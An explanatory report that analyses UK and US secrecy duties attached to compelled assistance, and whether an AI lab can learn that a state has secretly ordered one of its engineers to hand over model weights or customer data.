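# Gag orders on compelled staff, and whether their employer can find out

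## What a gag order covers, and when an employer counts as knowing

A gag order, or secrecy duty, is a legal ban on revealing that a government demand exists, what it contains, or what anyone did to comply with it. (Courts also use the term for limits on what people may say about a trial.) Secrecy duties usually come with compelled assistance, which is help that a state legally requires a company or person to give its police or intelligence agencies. For example, a phone company might have to connect a wiretap, or an email provider might have to hand over a customer's records, without being allowed to warn the customer. The United Kingdom, the United States, Australia and China all have such laws. The laws differ in who the state can order to help, who must keep the demand secret, and whether a person who receives a demand may mention it at work.

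An engineer at an AI lab might have access to the servers that run its models for customers. The state where the engineer works could secretly order the engineer to copy files from those servers, or to open a way in, and to tell nobody. The files might hold customers' conversations or the model's weights, which are the numbers that training produces and that make up the model. RAND, an American research organization, has called weights the "crown jewels" of an AI organization because an attacker who has them can abuse the model almost without restraint. May the engineer tell the lab about the order? If not, can the lab find out some other way?

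Software companies have had the same worry. In December 2018, just after Australia passed a law on access to encrypted communications, the password-manager company 1Password asked whether an Australian employee might be "forced to lie to us". Macdrifter's *Does Australia's access and assistance law impact 1Password?* (2018) reproduces the statement. The Australian Department of Home Affairs says that agencies send their requests to the company and cannot seek help from individual employees.

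### Compulsion, silence and recruitment

A demand that an engineer do something is a separate obligation from a duty to say nothing about it. A state can impose one without the other, though both may arrive in the same document.

Unlawful pressure or recruitment, such as an intelligence officer offering an engineer money or threatening the engineer's family, creates no legal duty to obey or keep quiet. The engineer stays silent out of fear or self-interest. Labs have reason to worry about this too. According to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, an April 2025 report by the company Gladstone AI concluded that Chinese human and signals intelligence probably already reaches critical intellectual property at the leading labs, including model weights. That conclusion is about espionage in general and isn't evidence of how often Chinese authorities serve legal demands on staff. Recruitment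 and legal compulsion might look identical in a server log, since both would show an engineer with valid credentials copying files. But an honest engineer can report a bribe, while reporting a legal demand may be a crime.

The engineer may also have trouble telling them apart. A real official can make an informal request sound like an order, or can issue a lawful order and add a demand for silence that has no legal basis.

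Federal grand juries in the United States can compel witnesses to testify but usually can't stop them from telling others what happened in the room. A grand jury is a panel of 16 to 23 citizens that meets behind closed doors, hears a prosecutor's evidence and decides whether to charge someone with a serious crime. It can subpoena witnesses and documents, and a witness who refuses without justification risks punishment for contempt of court. Rule 6(e), in the US Code's *Rules of Criminal Procedure* (2023), lists the people who must keep silent: jurors, interpreters, court reporters, operators of recording devices, those who transcribe testimony, government attorneys, and certain people to whom those attorneys pass material. The rule forbids imposing secrecy on anyone else, including witnesses. The rule's advisory committee explained in 1944 that silencing witnesses seemed "an unnecessary hardship"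 and might cause injustice if a witness could not speak "to counsel or to an associate". The committee did not define "associate", but a colleague or an employer would seem to fit. An engineer who had to testify about their lab's servers could normally tell the lab the same evening.

The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Grand Jury Secrecy* found, however, that a handful of courts have claimed an inherent power to silence a witness where the need is compelling, and that prosecutors may ask a witness to keep quiet but may not insist. In Dykema's *Does Grand Jury Secrecy Apply to Witnesses Too?*, lawyers complain that the wording of some prosecutors' subpoenas leads civilians to think they may not talk. They call this a breach of the First Amendment's protection of free speech and cite *Butterworth v. Smith* (1990), in which the US Supreme Court held unanimously that Florida could not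 stop a witness from disclosing the witness's own testimony after the grand jury's term had ended. The holding is narrower than the complaint, because it leaves open what a state may do while the grand jury still sits. The federal rule protects witnesses in any case, but an engineer who believes a misleading subpoena will keep quiet at the lab just as one under a valid gag order would.

### Five features of a secrecy duty

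Five features describe most secrecy duties. The addressee is the company or person to whom the state legally directs the demand. The people bound may be a much wider group, including the addressee's staff, lawyers and contractors. A permitted disclosure is an exception that lets someone under the duty tell a named class of people, such as lawyers. The duration and penalty are how long the ban lasts and what happens to someone who breaks it. Review is the power to lift or narrow the ban. A judge or a minister may hold this power, or nobody outside the agency that asked for the ban may have it.

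A leak investigation at the New York Times supplies a compact example. In January 2021, as the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker recounts, the US Justice Department obtained a court order requiring Google, which ran the newspaper's email system, to hand over the email logs of four reporters without telling the Times. Google resisted, on the ground that secrecy would violate its contract with the newspaper. In March the court gave some way, in a one-page order, the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *In re Application of USA for 2703(d) Order for Six Email Accounts* (2021). Google was the addressee. The order let Google tell one person, David McCraw, a lawyer at the Times, and it bound Google, Google's lawyers and McCraw himself. It was to run until January 5, 2022 unless the court changed it, and telling anyone else required the court's approval. (A federal court in fact lifted the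 gag on June 4, 2021.)

The page names no penalty. KVIA's *CNN lawyer describes gag order and secretive process* gives the account of a CNN lawyer under a similar order, who learned that breaking it could bring charges of contempt and obstruction of justice. CNN could seek court review in that case, but it had to argue under seal, at one stage against a classified affidavit that its lawyers never saw.

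McCraw had received no demand and had nothing to hand over, but he came under the duty of secrecy by hearing of the order. Grand jury secrecy mostly doesn't spread this way. The Congressional Research Service notes that outsiders who learn of a grand jury matter are generally free to repeat it, even if they heard it from someone on the list of people bound to secrecy. The difference matters a lot to an employer, because if an engineer may tell the lab's lawyer but the duty then silences the lawyer too, the lab can hardly use the information.

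### What it means for a company to know

McCraw knew about the order but Dean Baquet, the Times's executive editor, did not, so whether the Times knew depends on whose knowledge counts as the employer's. Others there may also have known. *CNN lawyers gagged in a fight with Justice Department*, in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, reports that the government asked a judge to let a handful of lawyers and executives be told, under the same gag. The March order names only McCraw, so the others were presumably covered by a separate permission. At CNN, the order came through the parent company, WarnerMedia, whose servers held the email. CNN's lawyer could confer with counsel, but for almost ten months could not tell Barbara Starr, the reporter whose records the government wanted.

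The law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others, has a rule called imputation. Under this rule, an employer counts as knowing a fact its agent knows if that fact is material to the agent's duties, whether or not the agent passed it on. *When Is a Principal Charged with an Agent's Knowledge?* (DeMott, 2003) gives the example of an art collector whose agent discovers that a third person has a claim on a piece of land, says nothing, and buys the land for her. The collector takes the land subject to the claim, as if she had known about it.

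This rule has an exception for agents who owe confidentiality to someone else. Without limits like this, the lab would count as knowing everything its silenced engineer knew. What a lawyer learns from one client does not count as the knowledge of another, and a North Carolina court declined to impute to an employer what a company doctor had learned in confidence from employees. A gag order seems to create a similar duty, but DeMott does not discuss gag orders, so extending the exception to them is only an analogy. English courts also consider where the agent learned the fact. In an 1884 case, a company's secretary heard at a relative's funeral about a claim on its shares, and the court held that the company had no notice of it. Judges have been less lenient when someone suspects bad news and avoids looking, which English cases call "blind-eye knowledge". A lab that discouraged its security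 team from asking questions might therefore find it hard to plead ignorance.

Imputation determines who is liable to whom, but practical steps such as revoking an engineer's access depend on which people actually know of the order and what they may do about it. Lawyers may be able to challenge the order, a security team can examine the logs, and a board can move servers out of a country. Often only one of these groups knows. At Yahoo in 2015, the security team reportedly had to discover for itself an email-scanning program that the company's leaders had approved. This is partial knowledge, where somebody in the company knows but others who would want to know do not.

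Telecommunications companies routinely know only part of what authorities demand of their staff. Vodafone's *Law Enforcement Disclosure report* (2014) covered 29 of the phone group's operating businesses. In each, a small number of employees, usually with high security clearance, handle the authorities' demands. The law forbids them to discuss a demand with their line managers or to reveal that one has arrived, and in some countries they may not even reveal that the company has the technical means to comply. Individual directors therefore have only limited knowledge of specific demands. The parent company is in the UK, but each subsidiary operates under a local license and local law, so headquarters may know less about a demand than a fairly junior employee abroad. In a small number of countries, the authorities have their own permanent link into the network, and Vodafone receives no interception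 demands there. A later statement, Vodafone's *Refusal to comply with a country's laws is not an option*, describes much the same restrictions on staff.

All this is Vodafone's own account, though an unflattering one. On this account, a large firm can operate for years with managers who are not allowed to ask what their subordinates are doing. The company still knew a lot about the demands it received. It counted the warrants and published totals where the law allowed and governments had not already done so. Senior lawyers advised each local business, and the company refused some demands, mostly because of defects in the documents or the legal process.

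Employee-only compulsion would leave the employer knowing much less. It means serving a demand on an employee who may not reveal it to anyone at the employer, including managers, directors and company lawyers. Vodafone's cleared staff received demands on the company's behalf, in posts that the company had created and filled, whereas the engineer at the AI lab holds no such post. None of the engineer's colleagues knows about the demand, including those with authority to object to it on the lab's behalf. In practice the difference can be small. A subsidiary whose only cleared employee may tell no one anything knows little more than the lab does, though it chose that employee and can usually guess what the job involves.

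### The argument that an employer can be kept wholly ignorant

For a state to keep the lab in complete ignorance by lawful means, four things have to be true:

1. The law lets the state address the demand to the employee.
2. The employee alone can do what the state demands.
3. The secrecy duty covers the employer, so that telling the lab would breach it.
4. No permitted disclosure reaches the employer.

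If all these conditions hold, an engineer who obeys the law will do the work without telling the lab. If the law allows demands only on companies, someone must receive the demand on the lab's behalf, so the lab knows at least part of what is happening.

Acting alone here means acting without a colleague's approval and without leaving traces that a colleague would notice. Whether the employee can do so depends on the lab's access controls and on what the state wants. RAND points out that a lab can centralize weights on secured servers, whereas algorithmic insights, the methods behind a model, are scattered through code, documents, messages and people's memories, and can leak in conversation. An engineer might need a second person's approval to copy the weights, but not to explain how the lab trained them.

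The other premises are matters of law and have to be checked country by country against the text of each statute, with the ban and its exceptions checked separately. Some bans forbid only warning the target of an investigation, so telling the employer may not be a breach. Others forbid telling anyone and then list exceptions, and a single word in that list can matter a great deal. An exception for "legal advice", for instance, plainly lets the engineer talk to a personal lawyer, who has no duty to the lab, but it is less clear that the engineer may ask the lab's own legal department.

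## United Kingdom: disclosure only with permission

British authorities have three main ways to make people at a technology company help them in secret. A minister can give the company a notice requiring it to build or keep the ability to help. An agency with a warrant can serve a copy on anyone able to help carry it out. Officers who have encrypted data, or expect to get some, can order someone to hand over the key. None of these powers has an exception that lets an engineer tell an employer just because it is the employer, so the engineer needs permission. The power to demand keys is the narrowest of the three, but it most clearly allows the state to make its demand of the engineer alone.

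### Notices go to the company

The *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* is Britain's main surveillance statute. Under section 253, the Secretary of State (a senior minister, usually the Home Secretary) can give a technical capability notice, which orders a company to build or keep the ability to help investigators. Only a postal operator, a telecommunications operator or someone planning to become one can receive it. The notice might require the company to provide certain facilities, or to be able to remove encryption it applied itself. It prepares the company to comply with later warrants but doesn't itself require the company to hand over anyone's data. The minister first needs the approval of a Judicial Commissioner, one of the current or former senior judges who supervise surveillance powers. A second kind of notice, the national security notice, requires an operator to take other steps to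 protect national security.

The company learns of a notice before the minister issues it, because section 255 of the Act requires the minister to consult the company first. According to the Home Office's *Notices regime code of practice*, the company and the officials agree during that consultation who will receive the notice. If they can't agree, it goes to a senior executive chosen by the minister or the officials. (The Home Office laid this code before Parliament as a draft in March 2025, and the *Investigatory Powers (Codes of Practice, Review of Notices and Technical Advisory Board)* regulations (2025) brought it into force that June.) At least one person with authority at a lab therefore has to know about any notice the lab receives.

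Section 255(8) forbids the company, and anyone "employed or engaged for the purposes of that person's business", to disclose the existence or contents of the notice to any other person without the minister's permission. "Engaged" presumably covers contractors. Read literally, "any other person" includes colleagues, so the rest of the lab may know nothing about the notice. A company could hardly obey a notice that only one executive knew about, so the minister presumably gives early permission to tell a working group, but the Act doesn't grant it automatically.

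The code gives examples of people whom the minister might let a company tell:

- people who are working with the company to carry out the notice;
- other operators whose services the notice is likely to affect, or who are under notices themselves;
- oversight bodies and, "in exceptional circumstances", regulators;
- a legal adviser, for actual or expected legal proceedings.

The minister can also approve other disclosures in advance, including those to lawyers. Other British secrecy duties let people consult a lawyer without permission, but the code requires the minister's permission even for disclosures made to prepare for a lawsuit. The only body a company may tell without permission is the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office, the watchdog to which the Judicial Commissioners belong.

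The minister has to enforce this duty of silence through civil proceedings, typically for an injunction, because section 255 does not make breaching it a crime. A person who defied the injunction would risk punishment for contempt of court. Civil enforcement works better against someone who is about to talk than against someone who already has. The minister can enforce the duty against a person outside the UK only where a technical capability notice relates to intercepting communications or to communications data (records of who contacted whom, when and how). National security notices and notices that relate only to hacking into equipment are not enforceable overseas.

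A notice lapses after two years unless the minister renews it or varies it to add requirements, and either step needs a Judicial Commissioner's approval. It is less clear whether the secrecy also lapses, because section 255 gives it no end date. One could argue that nothing is left to keep secret, since a lapsed notice has no effect. But the Act imposes the ban, not the notice, and the company has still received a notice. The code's chapter on revocation and renewal does not mention releasing anyone from the duty. A cautious lab would treat the duty as permanent. Its application to an engineer who has since left the lab is even less clear, because the section covers people "employed or engaged" in the business without saying when.

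The company can ask the minister to review a notice. A Judicial Commissioner and a board of technical experts then report on it. The process should take no more than 180 days, and in the meantime the company need not make the changes it has objected to. The review concerns what the notice requires, and the code offers no separate review of the secrecy. This is one reason Apple's litigation, discussed later under court challenges, attracted so much attention.

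### Whether an AI lab is a telecommunications operator

Notices can go only to operators, and as the next part explains, only operators have to obey a warrant. Section 261, in the Act's *Part 9 Miscellaneous and general provisions*, defines operators far more widely than just phone companies. A telecommunication system is one that exists to facilitate the transmission of communications by electrical or electromagnetic means. Communications include data of any description, and signals "between a person and a thing". A telecommunications service gives people access to such a system, which includes helping them create, manage or store communications that the system may transmit. An operator is anyone who offers such a service to people in the UK or controls a system that is partly in the UK.

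A public chatbot seems to fit the definitions, since it receives a UK customer's questions and returns answers over the internet, and the lab stores the conversation. The Home Office's *Notices Regime Draft Code of Practice* (2025), the March text that later came into force, explains that the definitions are deliberately broad so that they cover new technologies, and gives web-based email, messaging applications and cloud services as examples.

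The case against treating a chatbot as a telecommunications service is that it exists to produce answers, and transmission is only how they reach the user. The Home Office accepts a limit of this kind, saying that providers of applications and websites are operators "only insofar as they provide a telecommunications service". An online marketplace might therefore be an operator because of its messaging feature. A lab could argue that its customer-facing chat service is covered but its training cluster is not. This argument seems decent for a lab that only does research, or one that licenses its weights for other companies to run. It is weak for the stored conversations of a lab with millions of British users. For model weights, its strength is somewhere in between, because the chat service can't run without them but they aren't anyone's communication.

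Ministers can exempt an industry. *The Investigatory Powers (Technical Capability) Regulations 2018* exempt companies whose only telecommunications service is part of banking, insurance or other financial business, but contain no such exemption for AI companies. A lab that serves the British public should probably assume it is an operator, at least for that service.

### Warrants: free to refuse, forbidden to talk

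Two types of warrant matter for the lab. An interception warrant lets an agency read communications while a system is carrying or storing them. An equipment interference warrant authorizes what is commonly called hacking, and it can cover communications, technical data about equipment and "other information". Customers' conversations could come under either type, while weights fit more naturally under equipment interference.

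An agency that holds an interception warrant can carry it out alone or get help. To get help, it can serve a copy of the warrant under section 41 of the Act on anyone it thinks may be able to assist, including a person abroad. Section 126 has almost the same wording for equipment interference. An engineer with access to production servers fits this description, so on a quick reading an agency could compel the engineer directly.

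The duty to comply is in other sections, though, and falls only on operators. Section 43 requires a postal or telecommunications operator that has received a copy of an interception warrant to take the steps the agency tells it to take, as far as is reasonably practicable. Knowingly failing to do so is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison. If the operator is abroad, what is practicable depends partly on the law of the country where it would have to act. For equipment interference, section 128 puts the duty on telecommunications operators alone. Failing to comply is not an offense under that section, but the minister can enforce the duty through civil proceedings against persons in the UK. For police warrants, the duty applies only for certain forces, such as the Metropolitan Police and the National Crime Agency, and only to steps that a minister approved beforehand.

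An engineer is not an operator in any ordinary sense. The lab seems to fit the definition better, because the engineer runs the system on its behalf. But the definition includes a person who "controls" a telecommunication system, and a government lawyer might argue that this covers an administrator with full access. Section 41 also refers to people whom the agency may "require" to help, which suggests that its drafters intended more than a request. Even so, neither section 43 nor section 128 provides a way to punish an individual employee who declines.

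The secrecy duty has no such limit. Section 57, in Part 2 of the Act (*Lawful interception of communications*), binds operators, everyone who works in an operator's business, and anyone who has learned about the warrant from someone else. Section 132 does the same for equipment interference. Both cover the warrant's existence and contents, any requirement to help with it, and the steps taken under it. If an agency shows the engineer a warrant, the engineer must keep it secret even if the lab turns out not to be an operator. The engineer may refuse to copy the files, but must not tell the lab about the request whether they refuse or agree.

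Unauthorized disclosure about an interception warrant carries up to five years in prison under section 59, compared with up to two years for an operator who disobeys the warrant. Section 134, which covers equipment interference, also sets a five-year maximum. There is a defense for someone who could not reasonably have been expected to prevent the disclosure, but it wouldn't help an engineer who deliberately told a manager.

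Section 133, in the Act's *Part 5 Equipment interference*, lists the exceptions, and none mentions employers. The first covers disclosures allowed by the warrant, by the agency holding it, or by the terms of a request for help. The agency could use this to let the engineer bring in a colleague or a manager. Other exceptions cover oversight bodies, including the Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament, legal proceedings and legal advice, and information about warrants in general (the rules on statistics come up again with warrant canaries). Section 58 groups the exceptions for interception under the same general headings.

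The Judicial Commissioners are the most useful oversight body for the engineer. The engineer may tell a commissioner about the warrant without anyone's permission, and the commissioner, a judge outside the agency, can authorize further disclosure, including to the lab. The Act does not require the commissioner to agree or set a test for the decision.

The exception for legal advice may give the employer another way to find out. It covers what a client, or a representative of the client, tells a professional legal adviser in connection with advice about these provisions, and what the adviser tells them. If the engineer goes to the lab's own lawyers, the client is the lab, so the engineer has to count as its representative for the exception to apply. The argument that the engineer does is quite good when the warrant concerns the lab's servers and the lab may have duties under it, but much weaker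 when the agency has deliberately approached the engineer alone. Section 133 does not define "representative", and with five years in prison at stake, an engineer would be wise to see an outside lawyer before relying on this argument.

### Keys: the clearest route to one employee

An older power, section 49 of the *Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000*, lets an officer with the right permission give a notice to anyone, operator or not, who the officer reasonably believes has the key to protected information. Refusing to comply is a crime. Open Rights Group's *Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000/Part III* gives the maximum sentence as two years in prison, or five where the case involves national security or child indecency.

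Protected information is electronic data that people can't readily open or read without a key. Section 56 defines a key as "any key, code, password, algorithm or other data" that gives access to the data or helps to make it intelligible. The Home Office's *Investigation of Protected Electronic Information* (2018), the code of practice for this power, adds that a key can be a fingerprint or something a person has memorized. An engineer's password for a storage system would count, as would the secret that unlocks an encrypted backup. However, an officer can't demand a key that is meant only for generating electronic signatures and that nobody has used for anything else. This exception should protect a key that a lab uses only to sign its software. Anyone who held that key could pass off altered software as genuine.

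The officer must also show that the demand relates to data the authorities have lawfully obtained, or are likely to, for instance by seizing a drive or intercepting a message. The demand must be proportionate, and necessary for a purpose such as national security or the detection of crime. There must be no other reasonably practicable way to get the data in readable form.

Under these conditions, a notice can require the engineer to hand over readable data or the key to it, but not to build a back door or explain how the lab trained its model. But the power also covers data that the authorities are only "likely to" get. Under the Home Office's code, officers can seek permission for a key notice at the same time as they seek the warrant that will bring in the data, and the code lists equipment interference warrants as one source of such data. On that reading, an agency with a warrant to enter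 the lab's storage could order the engineer to give up the password and then copy the weights itself.

In a company, the notice normally has to go to someone senior. Section 49(5) applies when more than one person has the key, one of them has it as an officer or employee of a company, and another is the company itself or someone else who works there. The person giving the notice then cannot give it to an ordinary employee unless it appears that no senior officer or more senior employee is reasonably practicable to reach. A senior officer is a director, manager, secretary or similar officer.

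The rule normally protects even an engineer who is the only person to know a work password. Under section 56, a person possesses a key if someone under their control has it, or if they have an immediate right to be given it. A lab would normally have that right over a work password, so the lab possesses the key too.

Section 49(7) makes an exception in special circumstances where giving the notice to the senior person would defeat its purpose "in whole or in part". If the police suspect a director of fraud, for example, they can go to somebody else. The wording isn't limited to suspects, so an agency might also argue that the lab's executives would change the password as soon as they heard, or would warn a customer under investigation. It would need to point to something about the particular case, since every company would prefer to know and that can hardly be a special circumstance. If it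 can do so, the law lets it give the demand to one employee and bypass everyone above them.

A key notice imposes a duty of secrecy only if it includes a secrecy requirement. Under section 54, the person who gave permission for the notice must consent to that requirement. The police, the intelligence services or certain other agencies must also have obtained the data, or be likely to obtain it, by means that it is reasonable to keep secret "from a particular person". The requirement binds the recipient and everyone else who becomes aware of it. The maximum sentence for tipping someone off is five years.

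The defenses are narrow. They cover talking to a lawyer about the effect of the law, certain disclosures by lawyers for legal proceedings, talking to a Judicial Commissioner, and disclosures authorized by the commissioner, the notice or the officer who gave it. Another defense, discussed in a later section, covers some automatic warnings by software. The Explanatory Notes to the 2000 Act explain that authorized disclosure lets people within an organization learn of a notice where that is necessary to carry it out, for example to fetch the key. A lab could therefore benefit if the engineer needs a colleague's help to comply. But this gives the engineer no general right to tell the lab, and an engineer who already knows the password can comply without help.

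All four conditions for keeping an employer completely unaware can therefore hold at once, though that doesn't mean they often do. The Home Office expects officers to demand keys mostly from people under investigation who refuse to unlock their own data. Its code also tells investigators to consider a business's need to protect its security, and to get written advice from a specialist government body, usually the National Technical Assistance Centre, before serving any notice. These safeguards make it unlikely that an innocent engineer would be served a notice casually, but they operate within the state, without the lab's involvement.

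### The London engineer and the US head office

Suppose the engineer works in London for the British subsidiary of a San Francisco lab, and an official hands them a document. If it is a technical capability notice, it should have gone to the person the company chose or to a senior executive. Because the notice will name the company, passing it on to the company is hardly a disclosure to an outsider, but the engineer would be wise to ask the Home Office who the proper recipient is.

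If the agency wants the lab to act on an equipment interference warrant, section 127 requires the agency to serve a copy in a way that brings the contents to the lab's attention. Giving the copy to a junior engineer with instructions to hide it from management would not seem to do that. If the agency wants only the engineer's help, the engineer can refuse but must stay silent, though they can see a personal lawyer or go to a Judicial Commissioner.

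A key notice leaves the engineer the least choice. The engineer has to comply or risk prison, and should check at once whether the notice contains a secrecy requirement. If it doesn't, section 54 does not stop the engineer from telling the lab the same day. The lab can reduce the risk in advance by splitting its most important keys among several people. Under the Home Office's code, officers may then have to give each holder a separate notice, or have one holder seek the others' help. All the holders might still be gagged, but the state would have to involve more of the lab's staff, and it would be harder to argue that nobody senior could be included.

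Telling the American parent in San Francisco is a further disclosure, even when the British subsidiary in London already knows. The two are separate legal persons, and none of these laws has an exception for companies in the same group. If the minister gives a notice to the subsidiary, its directors need permission before they tell the parent. The code does not list parent companies among its examples, but a parent that runs the servers might qualify as someone helping to carry out the notice, or as another operator whose services it affects. The minister can avoid the problem by giving the notice to the American company itself, which the Act allows for technical capability notices. That company then takes part in the consultation. The government can deliver such a notice to the company's London office, so the place of delivery doesn't determine which company is under the duty.

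The agency or a Judicial Commissioner can authorize disclosure of a warrant to head office, and anyone there who learns of it comes under the same duty of silence. Section 255 has no equivalent clause for notices. It binds the company that received the notice and the people who work in its business, so an American parent that learned of its subsidiary's notice might not be under the statutory duty. That gives a minister a reason to attach conditions to any permission, or to refuse it.

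Technology companies have complained that the secrecy keeps them from telling regulators in their home countries about a notice. The code allows disclosure to regulators where a notice may be relevant to their enquiries, but only in exceptional circumstances and with the minister's permission. It doesn't specify whether this includes foreign regulators. Under the code, the minister should work with companies to avoid conflicts with foreign law, and companies should raise such conflicts during the consultation. The consultation is when a US lab can ask whether its head office and its American regulators may know. The engineer with a key notice gets no consultation, and would have to ask the officer who served it or a Judicial Commissioner the same question.

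## United States: national security letters and surveillance directives

The FBI can use a national security letter (NSL), which goes only to companies, to demand a customer's records without a judge's approval. The letter usually forbids the company to mention it, but an engineer who sees one may take it to the lab's lawyers. US intelligence agencies can also serve a directive under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which orders a communications provider to help them secretly collect foreigners' messages. A directive is more worrying for an employer because FISA's definition of a provider includes the provider's employees. The relevant part of FISA expired in June 2026, but the government can keep using it until March 2027.

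### What an NSL can demand

Several statutes allow NSLs, and some of them cover only banks or credit-reporting agencies. The one that might apply to an AI lab is 18 U.S.C. § 2709, *Counterintelligence access to telephone toll and transactional records*, which requires a "wire or electronic communication service provider" to comply. Phone companies and email services clearly qualify. A lab could argue that a chatbot doesn't, because its users talk to a machine, not to one another, and because Congress wrote the section in 1986 with telephone and early email companies in mind. That argument is weaker if the lab's product also lets users message each other.

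The FBI can ask for a customer's name, address, length of service and billing records for local and long-distance calls. The section's opening sentence also mentions "electronic communication transactional records", which would include logs of who contacted whom and when. The later part that lists what the FBI may request does not repeat the phrase, so a company could argue that it need not hand over such logs. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, includes them in its list of what an NSL can obtain.

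On either reading, an NSL can't be used to obtain the content of messages, so it doesn't cover what a customer typed into a chatbot or what the chatbot answered. It doesn't cover model weights either, since they aren't records about a customer.

The FBI director must sign the letter, or a designee who is at least a deputy assistant director at headquarters or the special agent in charge of a field office. The signer certifies in writing that the records are relevant to an authorized investigation to protect against international terrorism or foreign spying. An investigation of an American can't be based solely on activities that the First Amendment protects. Since 2015 the letter has also had to identify a specific person, entity, phone number or account, so the FBI can't use one to ask for a lab's whole customer list.

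### A gag that leaves a way to the lawyers

An NSL is secret only if an official of the same rank certifies that a lack of secrecy may endanger national security, interfere with an investigation or diplomatic relations, or endanger someone's life or safety. The FBI must also tell the recipient about the right to judicial review. If it has done both, neither the provider nor any "officer, employee, or agent" of the provider may tell anyone that the FBI has sought or obtained the records. Until 2006 the ban applied to every letter, and section 2709 contained no exceptions, not even for talking to a lawyer.

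The current law allows disclosure to three groups:

- people who have to know so that the company can comply;
- an attorney, to get legal advice or assistance about the request;
- anyone else the FBI permits.

Both the company and its employees can use these exceptions. The second is worded more broadly than its British equivalents. It lets the engineer consult "an attorney" about the request, and a lawyer in the lab's legal department qualifies. The first exception also supports telling the employer, because the duty to comply belongs to the company and someone with authority there has to know.

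Anyone told about the letter under these exceptions comes under the same gag, and whoever tells them must warn them of it. If a lawyer and one engineer can retrieve the records between them, it would be hard to argue that the head of security needs to know. The lab could therefore receive an NSL without most of its leadership knowing.

If the FBI asks, anyone who has disclosed the letter, or intends to, must identify the people who need to know for compliance and those the FBI has permitted to be told. The requirement doesn't cover lawyers, so the FBI can use it to find out which engineers know about a letter but not which attorney the lab has consulted.

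### Penalties and the end of secrecy

A separate criminal statute, section 1510(e) of title 18, sets a maximum of five years in prison for breaking the gag. It applies to people who know of the ban and break it knowingly, "with the intent to obstruct an investigation or judicial proceeding". An engineer who tells a manager in the honest belief that the manager has to help with the request probably lacks that intent, though the disclosure could still be unlawful. Someone who tips off the customer would find it much harder to deny that intent.

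The gag has no fixed end date. In the *USA FREEDOM Act of 2015*, Congress told the Attorney General to adopt procedures for reviewing NSL gags and ending those the facts no longer support. Under the procedures adopted in November 2015, the FBI reviews a gag three years after the full investigation began and when the investigation closes. The gag then ends unless an official finds that one of the four harms is still a risk.

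These rules are better than the British rules on notices, which don't schedule any review of the secrecy. But if a gag survives the three-year review, the procedures don't require another until the case closes, and counterintelligence cases can stay open for many years. If the FBI sends a letter in the fourth year of an investigation, the procedures don't require any review of its gag until the case closes. A company that doesn't want to wait can ask for a court review, as a later section explains.

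### How many letters the FBI sends

The FBI sent 8,865 NSLs in 2025, according to ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026). That was about 18% fewer than in 2024. One letter can contain several requests, for instance when it lists three email addresses. The table combines these figures with those from the previous year's edition.

| Year | NSLs | Requests in them |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 10,941 | 32,617 |
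| 2023 | 11,158 | 32,946 |
| 2024 | 10,854 | 37,267 |
| 2025 | 8,865 | 29,203 |

ODNI doesn't explain the fall. It says only that its statistics fluctuate with operational priorities, world events and technology.

In a letter to Congress, the Justice Department (2026) divided the 2025 requests into three groups. The FBI made 7,519 requests about 1,962 "US persons", a legal category that includes permanent residents, and 14,004 requests about 3,819 non-US persons. Another 7,680 requests, about 1,690 people, sought only basic subscriber information, and the FBI does not have to sort those by nationality. The three groups add up to ODNI's total. The counts of people are less exact because two spellings of one person's name can count as two people.

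Older figures may be less reliable. *An Empirical Analysis on the Use and Reporting of National Security Letters* (2024) found inconsistencies within and between the government's sources, which are released as scanned documents in changing formats. The totals don't show how many letters went to AI labs, because they also include letters to banks and credit agencies. Companies are allowed to publish their own numbers only in broad ranges.

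### When an employee counts as a provider

Section 702 of FISA lets the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence authorize surveillance of foreigners believed to be outside the United States. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, a panel of eleven federal judges that works mostly in secret, approves the general procedures for up to a year at a time but does not approve individual targets. The two officials can then direct an "electronic communication service provider" to help.

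Section 1881(b)(4) of title 50, in the U.S. Code's *Additional Procedures Regarding Certain Persons Outside the United States*, defines that term in six parts. Parts A to C cover telecommunications carriers, electronic communication services such as email, and remote computing services, which provide storage or processing to the public over a network. Part D covers other communication service providers with access to communications. Part E, which Congress added in April 2024, covers "any other service provider who has access to equipment" that is or may be used to carry or store communications. Part F covers "an officer, employee, custodian, or agent" of any entity in the other five parts.

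Employees have been in the definition since 2008. In 2024 Congress added the word "custodian" to part F, but it made a larger change in part E, under which access to equipment is enough, even without access to the communications themselves. Congress exempted businesses that serve primarily as hotels, dwellings, community facilities or restaurants. A lab that offers a chatbot to the public probably already counted as a remote computing service. After the change, it would find it very hard to argue that it wasn't a provider of any kind.

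Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat and long-standing critic of Section 702, read the change very broadly. He told the Senate in April 2024 that the government could force almost anyone with access to a server, cable box or Wi-Fi router to help it spy. His hypothetical example was officials making a cleaner or guard plug a USB drive into an office server at night and forbidding them to talk about it.

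The Justice Department called the change a narrow fix. The surveillance court had ruled in 2022 that a certain type of company was outside the old definition, and an appeals court had agreed in 2023. In a letter to senators, the department promised to use the new wording only for that type of provider. The published rulings don't identify the company, but journalists have reported that the dispute was about data centers. The department also stressed that the government may not use Section 702 to target anyone inside the United States.

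Wyden has the stronger argument about what the statute's words allow. The department's letter is good evidence of what officials intended in 2024, but the promise isn't in the statute, and a later administration could drop it. His opponents can fairly reply that the cleaner in his example would be helping to collect a foreigner's messages, which is different from being the target of surveillance.

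That dispute was mainly about which businesses the law covers. An employer also needs to know whether the government may bypass the business and send a directive to a single employee. Taken literally, the definition allows this, because the government may direct any provider and the definition counts a provider's employees as providers.

On a narrower reading, part F exists to give staff who carry out a company's directive the same duties and the same protection from lawsuits as the company. Some of the surrounding text supports this. A directive must cause as little disruption as possible to the services that "such electronic communication service provider is providing to the target", and the lab, not the engineer, provides a service to the customer. A separate part of the U.S. Code, which protects those who help with surveillance from lawsuits, has a similar clause about employees in its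 definition of a provider. The narrower reading is probably closer to what Congress intended, but a government lawyer could point to the definition.

### Secrecy under FISA

A Section 702 directive has no list of permitted disclosures like the one for NSLs. The provider must help "in a manner that will protect the secrecy of the acquisition" and keep any records about the matter under government-approved security procedures. The statute doesn't mention lawyers, managers or colleagues. But a provider may challenge a directive in the surveillance court, and that right would mean little without a lawyer, so the provider must be able to consult one in some way.

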